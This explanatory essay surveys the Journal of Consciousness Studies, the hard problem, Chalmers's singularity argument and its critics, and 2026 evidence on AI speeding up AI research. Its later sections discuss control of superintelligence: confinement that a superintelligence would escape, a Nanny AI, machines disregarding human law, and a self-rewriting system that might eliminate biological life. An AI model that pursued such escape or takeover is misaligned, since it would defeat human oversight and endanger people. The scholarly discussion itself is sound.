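# The Journal of Consciousness Studies and its debates on machine consciousness and the singularity

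## What kind of journal is it, and how does it choose what to print?

The Journal of Consciousness Studies (JCS) is a peer-reviewed journal about consciousness that takes papers from the sciences and the humanities. Imprint Academic, a British specialist publisher, launched it in 1994 with the subtitle "Controversies in Science and the Humanities". Philosophers know it best for David Chalmers's 1995 paper on the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why experience accompanies physical or computational processing at all. Its editors have devoted special issues to machine consciousness since 2003, and in 2010 they published Chalmers's analysis of the singularity, a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems designs a more intelligent one.

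When the journal was launched in 1994, consciousness was only just becoming a respectable subject. In *The mind's pot-pourri*, a review of the journal's first year, the pharmacologist Susan Greenfield (1995) recalled that neuroscientists had distrusted colleagues interested in "the mind" much as they distrusted believers in UFOs. Popular books by Francis Crick, Daniel Dennett and Roger Penrose helped to change that. Also in 1994, researchers met in Tucson, Arizona, for the first conference in a series called "Toward a science of consciousness". The series still runs, and its organiser, the Center for Consciousness Studies (2025) at the University of Arizona, now lists AI and machine consciousness among its topics.

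Joseph Goguen, a computer scientist, edited the journal until 2006. Robert Forman, a scholar of mysticism, was executive editor in the early years. Goguen's successor, Valerie Gray Hardcastle, is a philosopher who works closely with neuroscience and psychology. She is still editor-in-chief, according to the Pari Center's biography *Valerie Hardcastle*. The journal came out twice a year at first and four times a year by 1999, and now usually publishes six double issues a year. According to LetPub's database entry *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, it publishes 58 articles a year, about 14% of them open access; the rest require a subscription or a purchase.

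### How a paper gets in

Greenfield described a two-stage refereeing procedure. A general reader vets each submission first, and it goes to an academic expert in the relevant field only if that reader thinks it suitable for a wide audience. So a sound paper that only specialists can follow fails before any specialist has seen it, though an eccentric theory can reach an expert if the paper is readable.

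In the first issue, quoted in Miller's *The Hard Sell of Human Consciousness (Part I)* (1998), the founders of the Journal of Consciousness Studies invited "all branches of scholarship" and hoped that people with different metaphysical views could argue fruitfully. On a 2014 version of the journal's home page, the editors promised to print serious papers in non-technical language and to seek out opposing views. They also declined to define "consciousness" for their authors, and wrote that most theories in so young a field were unlikely to last. That view gives editors less reason to reject a theory for being improbable, and more reason to print its critics alongside it.

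The journal began printing critical papers almost at once. Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff had proposed that consciousness arises from quantum events in microtubules, protein structures inside neurons. Rick Grush and the philosopher Patricia Churchland wrote a long rebuttal, and Penrose and Hameroff answered it in the following issue. Greenfield thought book publishing was too slow for such an exchange.

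Many issues have a single theme and a guest editor. The *Editorial Introduction* (2019) to an issue on the function of consciousness, for example, presents work by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists that grew out of a symposium in Edinburgh. The editors also publish target articles, inviting commentators to respond to each paper and its author to answer them.

### The hard problem, and what it leaves open about machines

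Chalmers's *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) was the journal's first great success with this format. Chalmers began by separating several questions that were all called the problem of consciousness. Some concern abilities: how a system discriminates between stimuli, integrates information, reports its internal states, focuses attention or controls its behaviour. He called these problems "easy" because scientists know that they can explain an ability by specifying a mechanism that performs it. He allowed that working out the details might still take a century or two.

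Chalmers held that the hard problem is different in kind because no answer of that sort solves it. Even if neuroscientists fully explained how a brain distinguishes red from green, stores the result and reports it, one could still ask why there is something it is like to see red, and why the processing does not go on "in the dark", without experience. He argued that this question involves no conceptual mistake, whereas someone who grants that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information and still asks why it is a gene has misunderstood the word "gene".

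Chalmers tested the argument on two leading theories. Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had linked consciousness to neural oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz, which might bind together separate pieces of information about one object. The psychologist Bernard Baars had proposed a "global workspace" through which specialised unconscious processors share information. Chalmers was willing to suppose that both theories were right about the mechanism, but he argued that neither explained why binding or global access should feel like anything.

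The editors let the people Chalmers criticised respond. His *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* replied to 26 commentaries, including those by Baars, Crick and Koch, Dennett, Churchland and Hardcastle. Dennett's commentary compared the hard problem to vitalism, the old belief that no physical account could explain life. Once biologists had explained reproduction, metabolism and growth, no further mystery of life remained. Chalmers had anticipated the comparison in the target article, arguing that life was always a matter of functions, so explaining the functions explained life. He took it as given that experience is a fact that needs explaining in addition to what a system does. Dennett denied this, and neither could prove his position from premises the other accepted.

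The hard problem is how to explain experience. Which systems, including machines, have experience is a separate question. Functionalists about consciousness hold that a system's functional or computational organisation settles whether it is conscious, whatever it is made of. On the biological view, consciousness depends on living or neural material, so a simulation of a brain need not be conscious. Chalmers held that functional organisation determines experience but does not explain it. In the second half of his 1995 paper, he defended "organizational invariance", the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience, even if one consists of neurons and the other of silicon chips.

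Both views have serious defenders today. In December 2026 the neuroscientist Fleming, in *The Elusive Self*, discussed a recent article in *Nature* by Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, who concluded that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is. In one argument, they separate consciousness from intelligence, which they define as doing things or performing functions. Chalmers drew a similar distinction in 1995, but he reached the opposite conclusion about silicon. Fleming objected that the definition is so broad that every capacity a cognitive scientist could measure in an AI system counts as mere intelligence. If so, no such measurement could be evidence of consciousness.

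### The founders' preferences

Chalmers was also one of the journal's first reviewers, and he was mildly worried by it. In *Review of Journal of Consciousness Studies* (1994), he noted that the editors admitted a preference for "radical" approaches, and the first issue reflected this preference. Hameroff wrote on microtubules, and the physiologist Benjamin Libet proposed a "conscious mental field" that might affect neurons. Another team suggested that taking an EEG reading might collapse the brain's quantum state. The psychologist John Beloff defended parapsychology, and Forman wrote on the Hindu Upanishads. Chalmers thought the most sober paper was the future editor Hardcastle's, on how the brain binds information together.

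He wrote that the issue gave the impression that consciousness researchers were neuroscientists, quantum theorists, parapsychologists or mystics. He regretted the absence of mainstream cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence, and feared that "too much spice" would lead conventional researchers to dismiss the journal. The editors soon filled the gap on AI by publishing "Consciousness as an Engineering Issue", also in 1994, by Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain.

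Five years later, the philosopher Ray Monk criticised the journal more harshly in his review *Woodstock of the mind* (Monk, 1999). He praised it for having the widest range of contributors he had seen, a line the editors later displayed on their home page. But he argued that they let the Tucson conferences set their agenda and that, behind a show of even-handedness, they favoured theories that would require physics to be rebuilt or draw Western science towards religion.

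As evidence, he noted that the first issue opened with interviews with Crick and Penrose, but that Crick's work on the neural basis of perception then almost vanished from the journal while Penrose's speculations prompted many articles. He also noted that the editors, in their introduction to that issue, recommended Eastern religions as a source of ready-made methods for studying experience. Two of the editors later reported on the 1996 Tucson conference, writing that Dennett "failed to convince" and describing Churchland's talk as a "cabaret show".

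This account of what the founders liked is hard to dispute, but it leaves out some of what they printed. Imprint Academic's contents list for one of the 1996 issues on the hard problem opens with Dennett, followed by Hardcastle's "The why of consciousness: A non-issue for materialists". The friendlier authors did get more room. Dennett's piece takes up three pages, against eighteen for Hameroff and Penrose and fifteen for Jonathan Shear, one of the journal's editors. But Churchland appeared too, with a commentary that renamed the hard problem "the hornswoggle problem", and Monk quoted both critics from the journal's pages.

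The choice of Hardcastle as Goguen's successor is stronger evidence against the charge, at least for the years after 2006. A journal that existed to promote the hard problem would hardly have chosen an editor who had called it a non-issue. Sceptics became more prominent in the journal under her editorship. A 2016 issue covered illusionism, the view that experience in Chalmers's sense only seems to exist, and included a paper by Dennett defending it as the obvious default theory. In 2018 the journal published Chalmers on the "meta-problem", the question of why people think there is a hard problem, which illusionists and their opponents can study together.

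Monk was right about the attention the journal gave the Tucson conferences, but less right about its deference to them. The journal kept publishing reports on them for years, alongside reports on the more conventional meetings of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. Some of the reports were rude. The anthropologist Whitehead (2004) reported falling asleep at the Tucson meetings once in 1998, twice in 2000, four times in 2002 and eight times in 2004, and called the sequence a geometric progression.

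Still, the founding spirit did not disappear. For the twentieth anniversary, Hardcastle (2014), in *Looking Back, Looking Forward, and a Challenge*, explained that she had invited the first volume's contributors to look back on their work since. Twelve of them appear beside her in Imprint Academic's contents list, and half of their titles concern quantum theory, mysticism, meditation or religion. These titles fairly represent the first volume's contributors but are a poor guide to what the journal was publishing by then.

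### Parapsychology, panpsychism and the journal's standing

The hardest test of the journal's open-door policy came in 2005, when the editors gave an issue to Rupert Sheldrake, a biologist whom most scientists regard as a heretic. In his first paper, Sheldrake argued that people can tell, more often than chance would predict, when an unseen person is staring at them from behind. The psychologist Atkinson explained in a commentary that the case rested on dozens of experiments. In most of them the observer sat in the same room as the subject, but in others the observer watched from a separate room, through a one-way mirror or on closed-circuit television. In his second paper, Sheldrake proposed that vision involves an influence passing outwards from the observer.

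Fourteen critics responded. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, a former parapsychologist, opened her commentary, *Confusion worse confounded* (2005), by telling the editors that they should never have published the papers. She pointed out that people do detect stares by ordinary means, since a pair of eyes at the edge of vision is conspicuous. Sheldrake used one phrase for both this normal ability and the paranormal one, so readers could not tell which a given survey or argument supported. He also admitted flaws in some experiments and then included them in his overall count. A specialist referee could have asked for these faults to be fixed before publication, but the journal's readers had to learn of them from the commentaries.

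Panpsychism, the view that some form of experience is a basic feature of all matter, is speculative, but established philosophers defend it by argument, and no experiment counts against it as failed replications count against telepathy. The journal published Galen Strawson's 2006 paper "Realistic Monism", which argues that a consistent physicalist must accept panpsychism. In 2021 it published both Seth's "The Real Problem(s) with Panpsychism" and Sheldrake's "Is the Sun Conscious?". Publication in JCS is therefore weak evidence that specialists find a claim credible, and the replies are a better guide.

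Any harm this openness has done to the journal is difficult to measure. ERIH PLUS, a European register of scholarly journals, has certified its peer review and scientific editorial board since 2016. LetPub gives it a CiteScore, a measure of average citations per article, of 2.4, which ranks it 115th of 891 journals in philosophy but only 309th of 570 in artificial intelligence. On a separate measure, it is in the third quartile for interdisciplinary social science. Philosophers cite less than scientists do, so the same score ranks higher in philosophy, and none of these figures isolates the effect of Sheldrake. Experimental researchers have also had an alternative since 2015, when *Neuroscience of Consciousness* began publishing with a commitment to natural science that the founders of JCS had deliberately avoided.

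## Will machines become far more intelligent than people?

Chalmers first thought about machines that design better machines as a graduate student in the early 1990s, but his article grew out of a talk. The organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York invited him to speak, and in 2010 he gave a plenary lecture on the singularity at the Tucson conference. Uziel Awret, of Trinity Washington University, discussed it with him at a closing party, and they agreed that it would suit the journal. Awret (2012) told this story in his *Introduction* to the first of two issues of commentaries that he guest-edited in 2012. Chalmers replied to the commentators that year.

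In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could then design a better machine still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Most of the later discussion took place on internet forums and in popular books. Chalmers (2010) set out the argument in numbered premises in *The Singularity*, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

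In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers sorted the 26 commentaries by their attitude to the claim that a singularity is likely. He counted about four as wholeheartedly in favour, eleven as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and seven as wholly sceptical. He left out the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness. The four enthusiasts were the AI researchers Marcus Hutter, Ray Kurzweil and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and the physicist Frank Tipler. Of the nine philosophers, only Selmer Bringsjord was wholly sceptical. These figures are not a survey of expert opinion, since Awret invited some of the contributors and others volunteered. Chalmers also complained that only three of the seven full sceptics had engaged with his premises in detail.

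### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then makes three claims:

1. People will build AI "before long", which he takes to mean within centuries.
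2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow, again within decades.

Each claim carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, as when people decide the research is too risky and ban it. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. But when he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not impose one, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

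The condition does not make the argument trivial, because inability does not count as a defeater. If systems more intelligent than people cannot design anything much better than themselves, the argument fails. The line between inability and a defeater is vague in places, and Chalmers admitted that a limit on resources could count as either.

Chalmers gave two arguments that people can build AI. The first is that if the brain is a machine whose parts obey laws, engineers will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the result will be an AI. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone here, so he could postpone the question of whether the simulation would be conscious. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

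Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people build it. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but he pointed out that it is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. If emulation came first, researchers could run emulated brains at high speed or in large groups to search for an extendible method.

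Chalmers recast Good's argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ as a mathematical induction. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers assumed that if one system is more intelligent than another by δ, the best system it can design is also more intelligent by δ than the best the other can design. So AI₁ can create an AI₂ that surpasses it by δ, AI₂ can create an AI₃ in the same way, and absent defeaters, each system will create the next. Enough of these steps lead to superintelligence.

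This assumption, the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It only has to hold for one type of system, over perhaps a hundred generations.

Suppose that each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and that superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence. After n generations, intelligence is 1.1ⁿ times its starting level, and this multiple passes 100 at the 49th generation. Chalmers also described a case of diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation still improves on the last, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

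| Generation | Every gain 10% | Each gain half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 106.7 | 1.21 |

The first generation is the same in both columns, so an observer who saw only that generation could not tell which process was under way.

Both columns rest on the assumption that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, which many researchers doubt. The choice of scale also matters, and Chalmers conceded that an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore offered a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning.

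Let G(x) be the level of G in a system x, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x can create. G is self-amplifying if two conditions hold. First, people can create a system with more G than they have. Second, from people onwards, whenever one system has δ times as much G as another, it also has at least δ times as much G′. If the first such system people create has δ times the human level of G, it can create one with at least δ² times the human level, and the nth generation reaches at least δⁿ times. H also rises if, for any level of H, a high enough level of G guarantees it. This link can be indirect. For example, skill at design may not make a system happy, but it might let the system create happy ones.

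This version of the argument avoids the objection that there is no such thing as general intelligence, but not the objection about diminishing returns, because its requirement on G and G′ restates the proportionality thesis.

### Can people build AI at all?

Several commentators doubted that people would build human-level AI. Greenfield argued that the brain does not work by computation. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stressed that intelligence depends on a body and its surroundings. Chalmers replied that his argument does not equate intelligence with information-processing. He added that if intelligence needs a body, engineers can put the AI in a robot or simulate an environment along with the brain.

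The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky had suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate. A more complex emulation would take more resources, and Chalmers relied on his generous time limit to allow for this. He gave until the end of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for whatever else in the brain matters to intelligence, and one more for the body and its environment. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Such a long time limit makes his first claim hard to refute, but also less informative about what people now alive will see.

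Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a subtler problem for the argument from evolution. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wondered about it would live on one of those planets, so its evolution here is poor evidence that it evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom also suggested ways round the problem. One is to look at intelligence that evolved separately, as in octopuses, since observers could exist on a planet without it. Another is the "self-indication assumption", which gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist, and so favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers was sympathetic to both, but because of these doubts he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

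Bringsjord drew on the theory of computation to hold that human minds can do things no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can. He argued that AI belongs to the class of Turing machines, and that no member of that class can create a member of the higher class, where he placed people. Chalmers answered that Bringsjord's commentary gave no argument for placing people there. If people do belong in the higher class, Chalmers replied, some natural process must put them there, and engineers might use the same process. If human minds are in the lower class, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and there may be plenty of room above Einstein within it. This last point is the most damaging, because it means Bringsjord's classes do not measure what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

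The AI researcher Igor Aleksander thought that designers would need complete knowledge of their own minds to build a greater one. Chalmers replied that machine learning or artificial evolution might produce one without such knowledge. He has turned out to be right, since today's systems come from machine learning and their designers have no complete theory of human or artificial thought.

### Would the improvement continue?

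The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to the last step of the argument, pointing out that a series of ever smaller improvements can reach a limit, as in the right-hand column above. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition, under which each system in the series surpasses its creator by at least δ, so the steps do not shrink. The reply is correct, but McDermott could accept the definition and instead deny that the series continues.

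Chalmers thought it would be very surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the greatest possible intelligence. He also expected more intelligent systems to find new methods instead of stretching one method to its limit. Even if intelligence levelled off, speed might still give machines much of their advantage over people. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and judged its lead over people to be at least as large as a human's over a dog, if not a human's over a mouse.

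The economist Robin Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that intelligence will grow enormously anyway, because IQ scores already rise by about three points per decade and cultures develop as well. Chalmers replied that three centuries at that rate would add 90 points, which is AI+ at best. This calculation doesn't address Hanson's further claim that the relevant measure is what whole societies can do. Hanson suggested, without arguing for it, that societies would match the gains of the last 100,000 years within a few centuries. Chalmers saw no reason to expect this.

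The philosopher Jesse Prinz drew on Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that a civilisation able to simulate minds would probably create far more simulated people than unsimulated ones. Prinz reasoned that if a singularity is likely, we are probably simulated already, and our creators will destroy us before we become intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved and pose little danger to anyone. In any case, destruction by one's creators is a defeater, so Prinz's story is compatible with Chalmers's conclusion.

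Chalmers was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected his whole argument might depend on it. His complaint is a little harsh, since McDermott came close to the issue and Awret's summary of Aleksander's commentary includes the suggestion that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design.

One of the best tests of the thesis came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. If we taught someone to teach better than any existing teacher, this "superteacher" could produce even better teachers, because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would accept this argument, and Chalmers listed the likely reasons. We may not be able to train the first superteacher, and a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, especially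 as they approach the limits of the human brain. Someone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing AI is different.

### Thorstad's case against proportionality

Twelve years after the symposium, Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gave the proportionality thesis the attention Chalmers had wanted. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, was willing to grant that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubted that rapid improvement would continue from there.

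Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for over forty drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation; by the 2000s they won less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but only because a vast increase in staff and money made up for an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AI researchers will face it too.

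Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Performance also rises more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear progress. If intelligence grew in step with hardware, he adds, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

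Chalmers offers little positive evidence. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability, between Alan Turing and an average person, made the difference between inventing a computer and inventing "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Finally, he doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small. These objections succeed. Like the first row of the table, the example cannot show which column comes next.

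Thorstad is less convincing on how much growth a singularity requires. Much of his scepticism concerns growth that approaches infinity in a finite time. As a warning, he cites a 1960 model that predicted an infinite world population by 2026. But Chalmers claimed only that AI++ would follow AI+ within decades. By Thorstad's own figures, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, which is too slow for the explosion he has in mind but fast enough for Chalmers's claim. Such growth would still have to last two decades, and the fishing problem remains.

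Defenders of the hypothesis have used this gap. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini distinguish weak and strong versions of the hypothesis. They argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for safety, and they offer a mathematical model of the conditions for strong growth. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more, concluding that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

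### AI systems in AI research

Some direct evidence on the argument appeared in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's researchers hand to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Choosing experiments and inventing methods are closer to what Good had in mind. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), in *TasteVal*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts. But when Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate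 AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%.

The evaluation group METR tried to measure the combined effect at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data and staff interviews over 11 weeks. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and it tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found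 most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning in full.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* what a doubling of the pace of progress would imply. Progress depends on computing power for experiments and training as well as on researchers' labour, so labour must speed up by much more than two times, perhaps four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the doubled pace now requires labour to speed up by nearer ten times. Cotra thus accepts Thorstad's point about ideas, but on her model progress can still accelerate if AI's contribution grows faster than the problems get harder. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

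This is better evidence than the comparison with Turing, but it covers a short stretch of the curve, and people are still part of the process. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which counts against Thorstad in the short run. The finding does not show that the thesis would hold for the dozens of generations in Chalmers's induction.

Chalmers's own forecast has held up less well. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He believed the obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2030, which Chalmers cited as one of the bolder ones, now looks more accurate. The mistake doesn't weaken Chalmers's argument, which allowed centuries. The rapid progress even strengthens it,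 because it has come from machine learning, which he considered extendible, and not from brain emulation, on which he had mainly relied.

### Reception

Chalmers had hoped to interest academic philosophers and scientists in the subject, and the article soon circulated well beyond the journal. Susan Schneider, one of the commentators, reprinted it in the second edition of her anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy* (2016). Imprint Academic published the symposium as a book, *The Singularity*, edited by Awret, the same year.

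Writers on AI safety, many of whom worked outside universities, welcomed the recognition. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who became head of the Singularity Institute later that year, introduced the article to readers of the forum LessWrong as the first on the singularity in a major philosophy journal. In 2024 Thorstad criticised the two works he took to be the leading philosophical defences of the hypothesis, Chalmers's article and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

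## If superintelligence comes, could it be made safe, and could people survive as uploads?

Chalmers thought a singularity might end disease and poverty or might destroy all sentient life, and he did not try to predict which. He asked how designers could improve the odds of a good outcome, and divided their options into internal constraints, which limit an AI's abilities or values, and external constraints, which limit its contact with the rest of the world.

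One internal constraint is to build systems that answer questions or carry out tasks but have no goals of their own. Chalmers thought this a useful first step, but he expected people to build autonomous systems sooner or later. He therefore concentrated on values, by which he meant all goals, desires and preferences. An emulated human brain would start with human values, whose faults are at least familiar. For other kinds of AI, a programmer might write the values in directly, as a formula that scores outcomes. If the system learns or evolves, its designers set only the starting point, the process and the rewards, so they have less control over the resulting values.

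Even if the first machines have good values, later generations may not keep them. In a crisis, for example, an AI might have to build a powerful successor too quickly to get the successor's values right. Chalmers also argued that if a superintelligence valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human beings, we could not expect to survive in the long run. He suggested giving the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next.

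### Do better minds have better values?

Most of these proposals assume that an AI can become far more intelligent without changing its values. Chalmers traced this assumption to David Hume, who thought reason does not determine what anyone should want, so a perfectly rational being could have any values. Immanuel Kant, by contrast, thought some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral.

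If Hume was right, designers who give an AI good values can hope that it keeps them, but they cannot count on greater intelligence to correct bad ones. If Kant was right, designers have less control, because a sufficiently intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values as irrational. But its new values might be better, and an intelligence explosion could bring a "morality explosion" with it. Chalmers leaned towards Hume, as do most AI researchers, according to Awret.

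The Kantian hope is fragile, since intelligence might not bring the kind of rationality Kant had in mind. A machine could also revise its values without becoming kinder. Awret's own example is the "Gödel machine", designed by Schmidhuber, a program that can rewrite itself, including its goals. Awret counted such machines as Kantian even if they decided to rid the planet of biological life. It is therefore safer to plan as if Hume was right, because doing so needlessly would waste some effort, while wrongly relying on Kant could be fatal.

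### Nannies and contracts

Chalmers considered one main external constraint, which was to create AI inside a simulated world and observe it there. He concluded that completely isolating the system would be pointless, because people learn nothing from a system that has no effect on them, and that no form of confinement would hold a superintelligence for long. Confinement could still help people study earlier and weaker systems. In his commentary, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy connected the confinement problem with computer security research from the 1970s. Chalmers added that if the confined systems were conscious, switching off their world would be a form of genocide, though people could slow the simulation down.

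In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI with mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance that would hold back other AIs. It would be a deliberate motivational defeater, preventing a singularity for ever or delaying it until people understood how to bring one about safely.

Chalmers objected that a Nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time its makers finish, someone else will probably have a more intelligent system that the Nanny cannot control. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might stay ahead, but he doubted that countries could co-ordinate one, and a single breakaway group could ruin it. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that people would have to solve most or all of the problems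 of programming a safe superintelligence before they could program a safe Nanny. But the purpose of the Nanny is to give researchers time to solve those problems. This objection is more damaging than Chalmers's because it would apply even if the whole world co-operated.

In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), Hanson compared the conflict between humans and intelligent machines to a familiar one between overlapping generations. Children begin at the mercy of their elders, but the elders later weaken as the children grow more capable, and Hanson noted that the young may then defer to the old less than the old would like. Societies manage this partly through law. He proposed binding contracts under which the older generation pays the younger to preserve certain loyalties.

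Chalmers saw two problems with Hanson's plan, both due to the enormous difference in power between people and the machines. The machines might gain more by ignoring people than from anything people could offer them, and they might have no reason to respect human law. He pointed to what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. So even Hanson's plan depends on giving the machines suitable values.

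Hanson's partial answer, from an earlier comment he quoted in his blog post *Chalmers Reply #2*, was that people and robots should keep the peace between them with the same institutions that each group uses internally. Machines that relied on contracts with one another would then have a reason not to undermine contract law. But Chalmers's objection still stands, because the machines could make an exception for humans, much as colonial powers upheld contracts among their own citizens while breaking treaties with the peoples they conquered.

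### Joining the machines

Chalmers saw four possible futures for people in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He preferred the last, in which people become superintelligent themselves. Because biological brains are slow, he thought this would eventually mean leaving them behind, by uploading. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, a reprint of this part of the target article, describes several methods:

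- Destructive uploading might be the first to become feasible. Technicians freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the results into a computer model.
- In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it and then takes its place. Other devices do the same until no neurons remain.
- Nondestructive uploading leaves the original brain intact. It would need a scanner far more precise than any that existed when Chalmers wrote.
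- Reconstructive uploading works from records such as brain scans, genetic material, videos and writings. A superintelligence might use them to rebuild someone who died long before.

Anyone offered one of these procedures would want to know whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person.

### Would an upload be conscious?

An upload would not be conscious on the biological view, but it almost certainly would be on the functionalist view. Chalmers admitted that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but noted that nobody knows how neurons do it either. To decide between the two views, he imagined replacing a brain one neuron at a time.

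Each silicon part receives and sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces. This assumes that a computer can reproduce everything a neuron contributes to how the brain works. If so, the person behaves just as before, and someone who called herself conscious still does after the last neuron is replaced. Her consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.

Suppose consciousness vanished suddenly when one part was replaced. The engineers could repeat the procedure and replace that part in ten smaller steps. Consciousness would either fade over the ten steps or vanish at one of them, in which case they could divide that step again. Eventually, either consciousness fades or a person's entire experience depends on one tiny component. Chalmers found the second possibility extremely unlikely.

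If consciousness fades, at some stage the person has lost part of it. She might hear but no longer see, or see only in black and white. Yet she still describes the colours of a sunset and insists nothing has changed. Chalmers thought she would believe this too, so she would be conscious but profoundly wrong about her own experience. He found this implausible as well, and concluded that her consciousness would stay. Philosophers call this the "fading qualia" argument, qualia being the felt qualities of experience.

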